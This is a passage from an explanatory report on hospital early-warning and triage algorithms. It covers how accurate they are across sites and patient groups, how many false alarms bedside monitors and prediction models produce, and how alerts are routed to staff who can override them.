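### New hospitals, later years and different patients

A model fitted to one hospital's data reflects that hospital's practices as well as its patients' physiology. Another hospital may order fewer blood tests, measure vital signs less often or record the same drug under a different name. It may also move patients to its ICU earlier, which changes the event the model is meant to predict.

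In the New Haven comparison, accuracy varied substantially even within one hospital system. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.856 at one hospital and 0.727 at another, where it did worse than the much simpler MEWS. Differences between the patients must explain part of the gap, because NEWS, which isn't fitted to any particular hospital's data, also fell, from 0.870 to 0.784. The second hospital had the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and ICU transfer. But the Epic index lost more accuracy than NEWS did, and eCART lost less, falling from 0.931 to 0.866.

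CLEW Medical expects to retrain its models for hospitals whose records or monitoring differ. The 2024 clearance allows this without a new application if each new model has a sensitivity of at least 60% and a PPV of at least 10%. The company must test each model on data from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half of the data. This guards against a model that works in only one place, but a pooled result can still hide poor accuracy at one hospital.

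Models can also lose accuracy as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. In the data that AgileMD submitted to FDA, eCART's AUROC was 0.835 for admissions from 2009 to 2023 and 0.828 for admissions to the same three health systems in 2023 and 2024. The drop is tiny, but sensitivity at the high-risk threshold fell from 38.6% to 33.7%, which would mean 49 more missed deteriorations in every 1,000. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC could overlook such a change.

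The same threshold can also give very different results for different illnesses. In the same submission, 7.5% of all eCART scores were 93 or higher, compared with 17% among patients with COVID-19. Sensitivity was higher for these patients too (70%, against 52% overall), and the PPV was about the same. A ward full of COVID-19 patients would therefore have had more than twice as many alerts as usual, with each alert about as likely to be correct.

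The differences between racial groups were smaller. eCART's AUROC was 0.831 for Black patients and 0.834 for white patients, but at the moderate-risk threshold its sensitivity was 48.1% for Black patients and 52.3% for white patients. The score therefore missed about 42 more of every 1,000 events among Black patients. Sensitivity was lowest for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 46.6%. The submission doesn't explain the gap. The finger sensor may contribute, because it can overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin and so make a patient look healthier than they are.

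In these comparisons, the hospital's own decisions also serve as the correct answer, since most of the events were transfers to intensive care. If doctors were slower to transfer patients from one group, a justified alert about one of them could count as false. A score that learned to give those patients lower risks would then look more accurate.

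## How many false alarms do these systems produce, and can they be reduced?

Most deterioration alerts are false at the thresholds hospitals use, and they go to nurses who may already hear bedside alarms all day. The harm an extra alert does depends partly on how many alarms those nurses have learned to ignore.

### Bedside monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) provides one of the most detailed counts, covering every alarm from 77 beds in five adult ICUs in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

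The widely quoted figure that 88.8% of heart-rhythm alarms are false also comes from this study. Four nurse researchers judged 12,671 alarms of six types, including those for a stopped heart. They checked all seven ECG traces and, where available, the arterial pressure and the finger-sensor pulse. If an alarm indicated a stopped heart while the arterial pressure kept pulsing, they classed it as false. When pairs of researchers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

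One patient produced 45% of those 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat was faint in most of the ECG traces, and the monitor kept failing to count it. The researchers judged only about 3% of the audible alarms, and none of those for breathing, oxygen or blood pressure. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for a type of slow rhythm. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Abdelbaky, Elmasry and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 88.8% figure without these qualifications. The figure is good evidence that most rhythm alarms in those units were false, but not a general rate for hospital alarms.

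An alarm can also be correct and still not need a response. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients in a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They counted an alarm as valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and as actionable if it also warranted treatment or a consultation.

| Alarms | Valid | Actionable |
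|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Intensive care, blood oxygen | 82.7% | 38.6% |
| Intensive care, all types | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Ward, blood oxygen | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Ward, all types | 38.9% | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the children's heart-rate alarms in intensive care were valid, so a better sensor would have prevented few of them. The alarm limits were too tight for those children. On the ward, most alarms were invalid.

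The researchers preferred patients with many alarms, so their counts are probably higher than usual. But a larger video study of 100 children on a hospital medical unit found that an even smaller share of alarms, 50 of 11,745, were actionable, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who have heard many false alarms may respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a death that received press attention in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

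False alarms are partly a deliberate choice. Designers set limits that catch the slightest abnormality because they regard a missed emergency as worse than a false alarm, a policy that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. This policy assumes that people will keep responding, but Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people in their experiment matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. If one alarm in ten is real, such a person answers about one in ten and, with no way of telling the alarms apart, would miss about nine in ten real emergencies. Nurses should do better because the tone, the screen and their knowledge of the patient help them choose which alarms to answer.

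Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer when the same patient had had more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, and the study was too small to separate them. The delay could also be a sensible choice, since a nurse who has repeatedly reattached a child's loose sensor has reason to finish another task first.

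Much of the other evidence comes from nurses' own reports. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, which were accepted regardless of quality. In one of them, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A difference would be expected if fatigue simply built up with exposure, but a survey that small could easily miss it.

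### Predictions compared with monitor alarms

Alerts from machine learning models could in principle be much rarer than monitor alarms. In *Application of machine learning models to biomedical and information system signals*, Lilly, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained an algorithm to predict when critically ill adults would need intubation or drugs to support blood pressure. They compared its notifications with tele-ICU system alerts and bedside monitor alarms.

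| Warning | Accuracy | Number of warnings relative to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned notifications | 0.87–0.94 | 1 |
| Tele-ICU system alerts | 0.28–0.53 | about 50 |
| Bedside monitor alarms | 0.019–0.028 | about 500 |

The figure of 500 comes from multiplying two of the reported ratios, since the tele-ICU system gave about a tenth as many warnings as the monitors. The algorithm performed similarly at a separate academic hospital and in patients with COVID-19.

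The models belong to CLEW Medical, the maker of CLEWICU. Physicians on its advisory board and data scientists supported the study, according to CLEW Medical's *New Study Finds AI-Driven Prediction Models Accurately Predict Critical Care Patient Deterioration*. The company reports that the monitors produced 150 alarms per patient per day, 147 of them false. If the ratios in the table hold, the algorithm would send about 0.3 notifications per patient per day, or one every three days.

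The accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between the algorithm and the monitors. Because events are rare, the algorithm's accuracy of 0.87 to 0.94 mostly reflects uneventful periods in which it correctly gave no warning. In CLEW Medical's own tests for FDA, fewer than one alert in four was correct. Monitors sound so often that probably almost no uneventful period passed without an alarm, which would make their accuracy roughly the share of alarms that were correct. Three correct alarms out of 150 is 2%, close to the monitors' reported accuracy.

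Monitor alarms are also an unfair comparison for an algorithm that predicts events up to eight hours ahead, because the alarms are meant to warn of present danger. If an alarm prompts a nurse to put a slipped oxygen mask back on a patient, it was useful, but it counts as false in this test because no intubation followed. The algorithm also can't alert staff that a heart has just stopped. The existing tele-ICU alerts are a better comparison, since remote staff also use them to find patients who are getting worse. However, Lilly and colleagues appear to have measured those alerts in a different group of patients from the one used to test the algorithm.

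The results suggest that CLEW Medical's notifications are a much better way to choose which patients a remote nurse should review, but they don't show that an ICU could turn off its monitors. If the monitors stay on, a bedside nurse still hears 150 alarms a day per patient, plus an occasional notification.

### What each method costs in missed events

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce alerts. *Early prediction of need for invasive mechanical ventilation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicts whether a newborn in intensive care will need a ventilator within eight hours. As the threshold rose, false alerts fell quickly, but sensitivity also fell quickly. Some of the researchers worked for VUNO, a company in Seoul.

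| Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 72.5% | 4.6% | 21 |
| 0.66 | 57.4% | 12.7% | 7 |
| 0.73 | 48.3% | 24.0% | 3 |
| 0.81 | 34.6% | 42.9% | 1.3 |

These figures count entries in the record, so the model could miss one entry and still catch the same baby at the next one. In a related comparison, a higher threshold cut alerts from 226 to 14 per day per 100 beds but also lowered sensitivity from 68% to 32%.

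A better model avoids that trade-off. At the same 68% sensitivity, a simple newborn early warning score would have produced 1,382 alerts a day. Clinicians may also prefer a low threshold for the most dangerous conditions. Those interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted sepsis alerts to miss few cases, even if that meant more false positives.

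Changing the alarm limits for one patient can remove thousands of alarms. A patient in San Francisco with persistent atrial fibrillation had a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, and staff had left the upper limit at the hospital's default of 130. The monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A limit of 150 would have prevented many of them, but no alarm would then have sounded if the rate had climbed to 149. Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors prompt nurses to make such changes. Philips (2026), which sells software for doing this, reports that the software was associated with modest reductions of 9.3% in heart-rate alarms and 11.8% in breathing-rate alarms.

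Another method is to wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm, since many abnormal readings correct themselves. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which a delay of 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%, but the analysis did not examine what happened to patients. Their own data show how long a delay might be safe for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for this rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms. Twelve lasted at least 30 seconds, and all twelve were life-threatening, so a 30-second delay would have held back the alarm for half a minute when patients needed immediate help.

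Silencing repeat alerts does no harm if staff handled the first one correctly, but if they wrongly dismissed it, the patient can get worse before the system alerts again. With a six-hour silence, an alert at 01:00 for the man on the surgical ward would have blocked any further alert until 07:00, when he went to intensive care. A system could reduce this risk by alerting again if the score rises sharply.

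Combining signals can remove false alarms with less delay. In San Francisco, 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart occurred while at least one of the seven ECG traces showed a clear heartbeat. A monitor that used all seven could have avoided most of these alarms. But more sensitive software may also detect a heartbeat that isn't there, because the heart's upper chambers can keep producing small electrical waves after the lower chambers have stopped pumping. Software that counted these waves as heartbeats could fail to sound an alarm during a cardiac arrest, so the US standard requires monitors to ignore waves below 0.15 millivolts.

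Machine-learning classifiers can be trained to recognise artefacts, such as the ECG pattern produced when a patient brushes their teeth. Abdelbaky and colleagues cite research in which these classifiers greatly reduced false rhythm alarms without missing real events. But real events are rare, and even if a classifier missed none of 100 real events in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Software that rejects only noisy recordings would also have limited value, because only 9% of the false alarms in San Francisco had poor signal quality. In a master's thesis at a Rotterdam children's hospital, van de Ruit (2025) set out to classify alarms by whether they were actionable. This is closer to what nurses need, but someone must decide what staff should have done about each alarm in the training data.

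### Declining to make a prediction

COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor from the University of California San Diego, gives no prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how it works:

1. Convert the patient's measurements, and the times when staff took them, into a shorter set of numbers that depends less on missing data and on one hospital's habits.
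2. Compare these numbers with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. If the numbers don't resemble either set closely enough, label the case "indeterminate" and give no alert.
4. Otherwise, calculate a risk score.

COMPOSER uses a method called conformal prediction to reject time windows with unfamiliar data, which might come from a typing error, a lack of blood tests or a type of patient who was rare in the training data. It rejected about 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Across the six test groups, it rejected every window before sepsis began for a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

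COMPOSER also silences repeat alerts for six hours. In ICU patients at a second hospital, it gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 from a simpler neural network. Yet PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both measures count the same alerts, correct alerts must also have fallen by about 84%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported sensitivity of 80% for both models. The two measures may count repeated alerts differently. Either way, about three in four COMPOSER alerts would still be false.

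Some of those false alerts may have been useful, because a nurse who checked on the patient might have found that they needed help for something other than sepsis. About half were for patients who, within 72 hours, had another serious problem or risk, such as needing a ventilator, or who developed sepsis too late for the alert to count as correct.

When a system abstains, staff could mistake "indeterminate" for "low risk". Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with these cases, and suggest recommending more blood tests when the cause is missing data. That would reduce alerts but add work. The San Diego group has since added another check for uncertain scores, in which a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025).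 This could remove false alerts, but the language model could also attribute real sepsis to one of the other conditions.

### Alerts and minutes on 100 beds

A hospital can estimate its workload from three numbers:

alerts per shift = deteriorations per shift × sensitivity ÷ PPV

A full 100-bed general ward where patients stay five days on average would admit 10 patients per 12-hour shift. If 4.6% of them deteriorate, as in the New Haven comparison of six scores, the ward would average 0.46 deteriorations per shift. At the moderate-risk threshold, eCART and NEWS each flagged about 84% of the patients who deteriorated. Counting each patient only once, the published rates imply that 19% of the patients flagged by eCART deteriorate, compared with 12% of those flagged by NEWS.

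The last column shows what would happen if eCART alerted on every score of 93 or higher. It assumes six scores per patient per day and uses two published figures: AgileMD's figure that 7.5% of scores are this high, and the 9% PPV reported for that threshold. The 3 minutes to review a record and 15 minutes to visit the bedside are also assumptions.

| Per 12-hour shift | eCART, first alert only | NEWS, first alert only | eCART, every high score |
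|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2.0 | 3.2 | 22.5 |
| False alerts | 1.6 | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| Minutes if a remote nurse reviews each record | 6 | 10 | 68 |
| Minutes if someone visits each bedside | 30 | 48 | 338 |

With repeat alerts silenced, the workload is small for a ward of this size. eCART and NEWS would each miss about one deteriorating patient a week. Without silencing, checking every alert at the bedside would take more than five and a half hours of staff time per shift. The rule for repeat alerts therefore matters far more here than the choice of score.

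Monitor alarms are far more frequent. If the monitors at all 100 beds sounded as often as those in the San Francisco ICUs, staff would hear 9,350 alarms per shift. Spending only 10 seconds on each would take 26 hours.

### Do new sensors replace alarms or add to them?

On an ordinary ward, many patients have no continuous monitor, so a new sensor with its own alarm can only add to the total. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) gives an idea of how much. Biofourmis, a company that sells remote monitoring, funded the study. It covered 526 acutely ill patients who wore sensors while receiving hospital care at home. The researchers compared fixed limits, NEWS and software that looks for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. They counted an alarm as useful if it was linked to a change in the patient's care. For 100 patients over a 12-hour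 shift, their rates work out as follows:

| Type of alarm | Alarms | Useful alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 158 | 12 |
| NEWS | 6 | 1.5 |
| Pattern-detecting software | 38 | 7 |

NEWS had the highest PPV, at 25%, but it gave nearly 90% fewer useful alarms than the fixed limits, and the software gave 40% fewer. Several alarms can concern the same problem, so a lost alarm doesn't always mean a missed patient. None of the methods was good at identifying patients who went on to have a safety problem (AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.66).

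Motion sensors can produce many false alarms even when they classify movements almost perfectly. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for recognising when someone wearing a motion sensor gets out of bed. At a threshold that caught 87% of bed exits, the software gave 0.7 false alarms per hour, or about 17 a day for one patient. Catching 94% raised the rate to 4 an hour. The researchers used public recordings. Patients who are asleep would probably cause fewer false alarms.

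Cameras could add more false alarms. In the Eindhoven ICU study, 12.5% of the camera's breathing readings could have misled staff. At one reading per minute, a camera would produce up to 180 such readings per patient per day. Some would wrongly look normal and trigger no alarm, but others would set one off unless the software waited for several abnormal readings in a row.

New sensors reduce alarms only if staff remove an existing source of alarms. For example, a camera could end alarms caused by loose breathing electrodes if the hospital trusted it enough to take the electrodes off. On a ward, a hospital could instead feed the sensor's readings into an early warning score without giving the sensor its own alarm. That would add few alerts, but if a patient suddenly stopped breathing, the system would not alert staff until the score changed.

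## How is deterioration detected in emergency departments?

Algorithms for ward patients rely heavily on measurements and blood tests from earlier in the stay. Someone who has just walked into an emergency department has no earlier measurements and may have no record at the hospital. A nurse takes one set of vital signs and asks what is wrong. The patient then sits in a waiting room, sometimes for hours, and may talk, eat or walk around. Patients who need to be admitted when no ward bed is free may spend the night on a trolley in a corridor, which hospitals call boarding.

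Staff may not repeat the first measurements for hours. Padaki and colleagues cite research in which emergency departments repeated vital signs less often than every two hours, and they suspect that crowding and boarding have made the gaps longer. A full set takes about five minutes, according to a study of four English hospitals cited in *Seconds Matter* (Khan, Boda and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, one nurse would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check 40 waiting patients once.

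Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at 18:00 with back pain and shivering, caused by an undiagnosed kidney infection. Her pulse is 94 and her blood pressure is normal. Over the next three hours, she develops sepsis in the waiting room.

### Triage

At triage, a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment, and level 2 is for those at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, they will probably need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Clearly abnormal vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2. The woman with back pain would probably be assigned level 3 and wait a long time.

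Triage nurses overestimate how urgent a patient's condition is far more often than they underestimate it. *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* describes a study of more than 5 million visits to 21 hospitals, in which nurses rated 28.9% of patients as more urgent than they were (over-triage) and 3.3% as less urgent (under-triage). These rates depend on how researchers decide afterwards what the right level was. A patient who recovered because of quick treatment can look over-triaged.

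The harm from under-triage depends on the illness. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Among those with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 33.3 minutes longer for a medication order. For bleeding around the brain, the delays were 2.4 and 17.6 minutes. Under-triage caused no clear delay in ordering an ECG for a major heart attack, probably because these hospitals record one quickly whatever the triage level, a fixed routine that can make up for a triage error without an algorithm.

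A triage model typically works in four steps:

1. The nurse enters the patient's age, complaint and vital signs as usual.
2. The software converts the complaint into a category or a set of numbers, and adds any medical history in the record.
3. A model fitted to past visits estimates the probability of events such as intensive care, emergency surgery or death.
4. Thresholds chosen in advance convert those probabilities into an urgency level.

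The model might estimate that the woman with back pain has a 4% risk of needing intensive care, mostly because of her age and the shivering. The software would recommend seeing her sooner if the hospital's threshold for level 2 were 3%, but would leave her at level 3 if it were 5%.

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, combined four studies of AI triage models in adults and found an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. The AUROC in a new study would be expected to fall between about 0.80 and 0.92. In four studies that compared a model with conventional triage on the same patients, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

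The review also projects that, per 10,000 visits, this could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more patients wrongly escalated. A department with 200 visits a day would catch one more critical case every one to four days, with about one or two extra false escalations a day. That would be a good trade-off, but the projection relies on assumed thresholds and an assumed rate of critical illness, not on counts of patients in a real department. Ashour and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show better outcomes or readiness for routine use.

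The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in working emergency departments. Their software uses decision trees, not a large language model, and shows the nurse a recommended triage level and the reason for it. Patients spent less time in the department overall, and nurses with the tool were better at recognising who would need admission, surgery or intensive care. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the triage software TriageGO, lists three of the study's authors as employees of Danaher, a diagnostics company.

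Large language models can also read the free text of a triage note. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system that looks up triage guidelines and similar past cases, which a language model then uses to assign a triage level. On a weighted index of harm from triage errors, the system scored 13.7 per 100 patients, compared with 19.5 for the triage nurses and 20.3 for a language model without the look-up step. It also over-triaged fewer patients than the plain language model. But this was a retrospective test by two emergency doctors in Hong Kong, so the software relied on information that people had already recorded. The ranking also depends on how the index weights a missed emergency against an unnecessary escalation.

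Nurses can overrule the software in the systems that hospitals use. With the tool that Taylor and colleagues studied, the nurse agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, then assigns a level. At UMass Memorial in Massachusetts, experienced nurses worried that the triage software KATE AI would make mistakes and that they would be liable. TechTarget, a trade news site, reports that managers worked with the nurses' union to make clear that nurses have the final say and will not get into trouble for overriding the software.

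A right to override recommendations protects patients only if nurses tend to reject the incorrect ones. A retrospective test like Wong and Wong's can't measure this, because no nurse saw the output in time to reject it. The closest evidence is about predicting admission, which is not the same as deterioration. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, triage nurses in a study by Nover and colleagues (2025) recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions and a model identified 70.8%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no better than using the model alone.

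That result is a little discouraging for human correction of the software, but it came from a statistical combination, whereas a nurse who overrules the software can act on something the software has no data about, such as the patient's grey skin. The accuracy figures, 81.6% for the nurses and 85.4% for the model, are also less impressive than they sound, because predicting that every patient would go home would have been about 80% accurate.

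### Predictions from a photograph or a short video

Researchers have tried to predict death from photographs of patients, which can show signs such as grey skin. *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) reports a study in which Heckenbach and colleagues trained software on pictures of more than 27,000 Danish emergency patients. The software's face scores predicted death within 3 days and within 30 days better than standard scores based on vital signs, blood tests or triage level. Some patients whom an early warning score had classed as low risk had high face scores, and they died about as often as patients in higher-risk groups.

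Part of the model's advantage may come from age, since a photograph shows roughly how old and frail someone is and NEWS ignores both. The researchers also tested the model on Wikipedia pictures of celebrities who had died. Most people in such pictures are not acutely ill, so if the model works on them, it probably responds to more than acute illness. A single photograph also can't show whether a patient has got worse in the past hour, which is what someone needs to notice about the woman in the waiting room. Heckenbach and colleagues want to combine the score with vital signs and laboratory results, and they call for prospective studies.

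A team at National Taiwan University Hospital combined video of patients' breathing with an ECG to predict hospital admission. For *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission*, they filmed 118 patients at triage for 30 seconds each, using a phone on a stand pointed at the masked lower face, neck and clothed chest. By March 2026 they had another 20 patients for an independent test, but only 10 of them had an ECG from triage. Even if the model were right about all 10, it could be wrong about roughly a quarter of patients overall.

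### Pulse and breathing in the waiting room

A camera that measured the pulse and breathing rate of everyone in the waiting room every few minutes could show that a patient was getting worse. This is difficult because people turn their heads, walk about and sit next to relatives, and the software has to identify whose face it is measuring.

In *Remote investigation and assessment of vital signs (RIA-VS)*, Malmberg, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype camera system on 214 patients who came to a hospital emergency department with suspected COVID-19 in 2020. The camera filmed each patient's face for 30 seconds from about a metre away, and the system estimated pulse, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. On average, the estimates were very close to the standard measurements, but individual readings varied more than those from the standard methods. The researchers wrote that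 the equipment needed technical improvement before clinical use.

A camera that measures pulse accurately on average can still be wrong about individual patients. Suppose four people have pulses of 70, 80, 90 and 120, and the camera reads 90, 60, 110 and 100. Both sets average 90, so the camera has no bias. But it reads 100 for the person whose pulse is 120 and 110 for the person whose pulse is 90, so the sickest person looks less sick than someone with a normal pulse. Repeating the measurement would reduce random errors, but not an error that persists in one patient, for example because of an irregular heartbeat.

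Khan and colleagues tested a later system from the same project, this time in Swedish primary care. Three of the four authors work for Detectivio, the company developing it. The patients were stable and sat about a metre from the camera, and the researchers did not enrol anyone who needed emergency treatment. The software amplifies small colour changes in the face, counts the pulse peaks, and measures breathing from the rise and fall of the shoulders. Longer videos gave better heart rates:

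| Length of video | Heart rates within 5 beats of the reference | Limits of agreement, beats per minute | Typical processing time on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 69.3% | −12.4 to 19.7 | 17 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 86.1% | −9.2 to 13.6 | 39 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 91.4% | −6.5 to 10.8 | 68 seconds |

The table leaves out videos that the software rejected for flickering light, blur, darkness or movement. Of 289 fifteen-second videos, 199 were usable for heart rate. (The 387 videos reported in the abstract as passing these checks are the total before the checks.) If the rejected videos are counted as failures, about 63% of the 289 gave a heart rate within 5 beats per minute of the reference. This percentage would probably be lower in a waiting room, where nobody asks people to sit still and face the camera.

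Breathing is the weaker measurement here too, though this isn't clear from the abstract, which reports that 98.4% of breathing rates were within 5 breaths a minute of the reference. That reference was a person counting breaths in the same 15 seconds of video, played in slow motion, so the result shows that the software counts visible breaths well. The researchers also compared the software with a count over a full minute just before filming, which is what a hospital would normally record. Agreement within 5 breaths fell to 89%, and the limits of agreement were about 7 breaths either way. Some of the difference arises because manual counts are unreliable, and some because breathing changes from one minute to the next.

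If a nurse counts 25 breaths a minute for a patient, the camera could show anything from 18 to 31. A rate of 25 scores 3 points on NEWS, which is enough on its own to require hourly checks, while a rate of 18 scores none. If staff used the camera to decide whom to examine next, a low reading could leave that patient waiting.

Accuracy depends on the method as well as the setting. When Khan and colleagues ran a version of the plane-orthogonal-to-skin method on the same 15-second videos, it overestimated heart rate by an average of 30 beats per minute. Their comparison may favour their own system, but a hospital still can't assume that one product's results apply to another.

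Padaki and colleagues reported much smaller errors from a Houston emergency department, but the 111 people they filmed were hospital employees and patients' friends and relatives, who sat still in a separate room. Nobody had a heart rate above 106, and all seemed to have a regular rhythm. Of the volunteers, 54 had skin of type V or VI, which is a strength that most camera research lacks. But they give no results by skin type, so the cameras may have failed to get a pulse more often in people with dark skin. Khan and colleagues have no results for those skin types either, because technical problems at one health centre spoiled the recordings of all 42 people there.

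Children are harder to measure and may be less willing to sit still. *Measurement of heart rate and respiratory rate using remote photoplethysmography in paediatrics* (Haas-Ferrua, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a trial at a children's hospital in Nice that will compare camera readings with standard monitoring.

There appears to be no published study of a camera system that alerts staff to deterioration in a working emergency department. In the Swedish primary-care study, doctors based every treatment decision on readings from standard equipment, so they never had to decide whether to override the camera's readings. It is unknown how nurses would respond if a camera's readings contradicted their impression of someone in the waiting room.

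### Patients waiting for a bed

By 23:00 doctors have diagnosed the woman's infection, given her antibiotics and decided to admit her. She stays on a trolley in the corridor until 07:00. If her NEWS score is 5, she needs observations at least hourly. If each set takes five minutes, hourly observations take 40 minutes of a nurse's time over the eight hours. Fifteen such patients would need ten hours of observations, more than one nurse could provide in that time even with no other work.

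Repeated vital signs taken in the emergency department predicted deterioration within the next 72 hours in a 2018 study by Quinten and colleagues, cited by Padaki and colleagues. This supports measuring boarded patients more often, but it doesn't show that continuous monitoring would lead staff to treat them sooner.

A wireless patch would probably suit a corridor better than a camera or radar unit because it moves with the patient. But someone would still have to measure the woman's blood pressure, and a fall in it is one of the main dangers of sepsis.

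Boarded patients have had blood tests and a doctor's assessment, so a ward score such as eCART has more data to use than a triage model does. But eCART's published accuracy comes from ward patients. Patients in a corridor may be sicker, and staff may take their measurements less often, so a hospital would need to check the score's sensitivity and PPV on its own boarded patients. The nurse or doctor who gets an alert can dismiss it, as on a ward. The New Haven comparison can't show whether they would be right to dismiss an eCART alert, because no staff saw those scores.

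### Remote emergency doctors

A small rural hospital may have no emergency specialist at night. Staff can call a remote emergency doctor, who sees the patient by video and advises on treatment or transfer to a larger hospital. This has the same gap as a call-only tele-ICU, because staff won't call about a decline they haven't noticed.

Remote clinicians can also do the first assessment by video, which is called tele-triage and doesn't depend on local staff spotting a problem first. Ashour and colleagues report that studies of tele-triage found waits for clinical assessment were 15% to 40% shorter, and the share of patients who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. If the woman with back pain would otherwise have waited three hours, a reduction of that size would have meant she was assessed 27 to 72 minutes sooner.

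A shorter wait gives patients less time to get worse unobserved, and staff can't detect deterioration in someone who has gone home. But wait times and the number of patients who leave before being seen are measures of speed. A remote doctor could see patients sooner and still miss more of the seriously ill ones, because the doctor can't feel whether an abdomen is rigid or a hand is cold and has to ask someone in the room.

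Bedside staff can reject a remote doctor's advice, but to stop an order they have to object before anyone carries it out. Waiting times and early departures can't show how often bedside staff disagree with the remote doctor, or who is right when they do.

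## Who checks an alert before anyone acts on it?

A hospital has to decide in advance who sees an algorithm's alerts first, who may dismiss them and who may order treatment, because bedside staff who doubt an alert can't argue with the algorithm as they could with a remote doctor.

Suppose a sensor had measured the surgical patient's breathing and pulse, and a risk score based on those readings had crossed the hospital's threshold at 01:00. The alert could have gone to his nurse, a remote reviewer or the rapid response team, or it could have appeared on a screen without paging anyone.

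| Route | Who can dismiss the alert | Who can order treatment | What the delay depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | The nurse, alone | The patient's doctor, though nurses can start some treatments | When the nurse has time to look at it |
| Remote reviewer | The reviewer, then the staff the reviewer calls | Usually the patient's doctor; in some tele-ICUs, the remote doctor | A chart review and a call, then the visit |
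| Rapid response team | The team | A doctor on the team or the patient's doctor | Whether the team is free |
| Display only | Anyone, by not looking | The patient's doctor, if someone calls | When someone next opens the screen |

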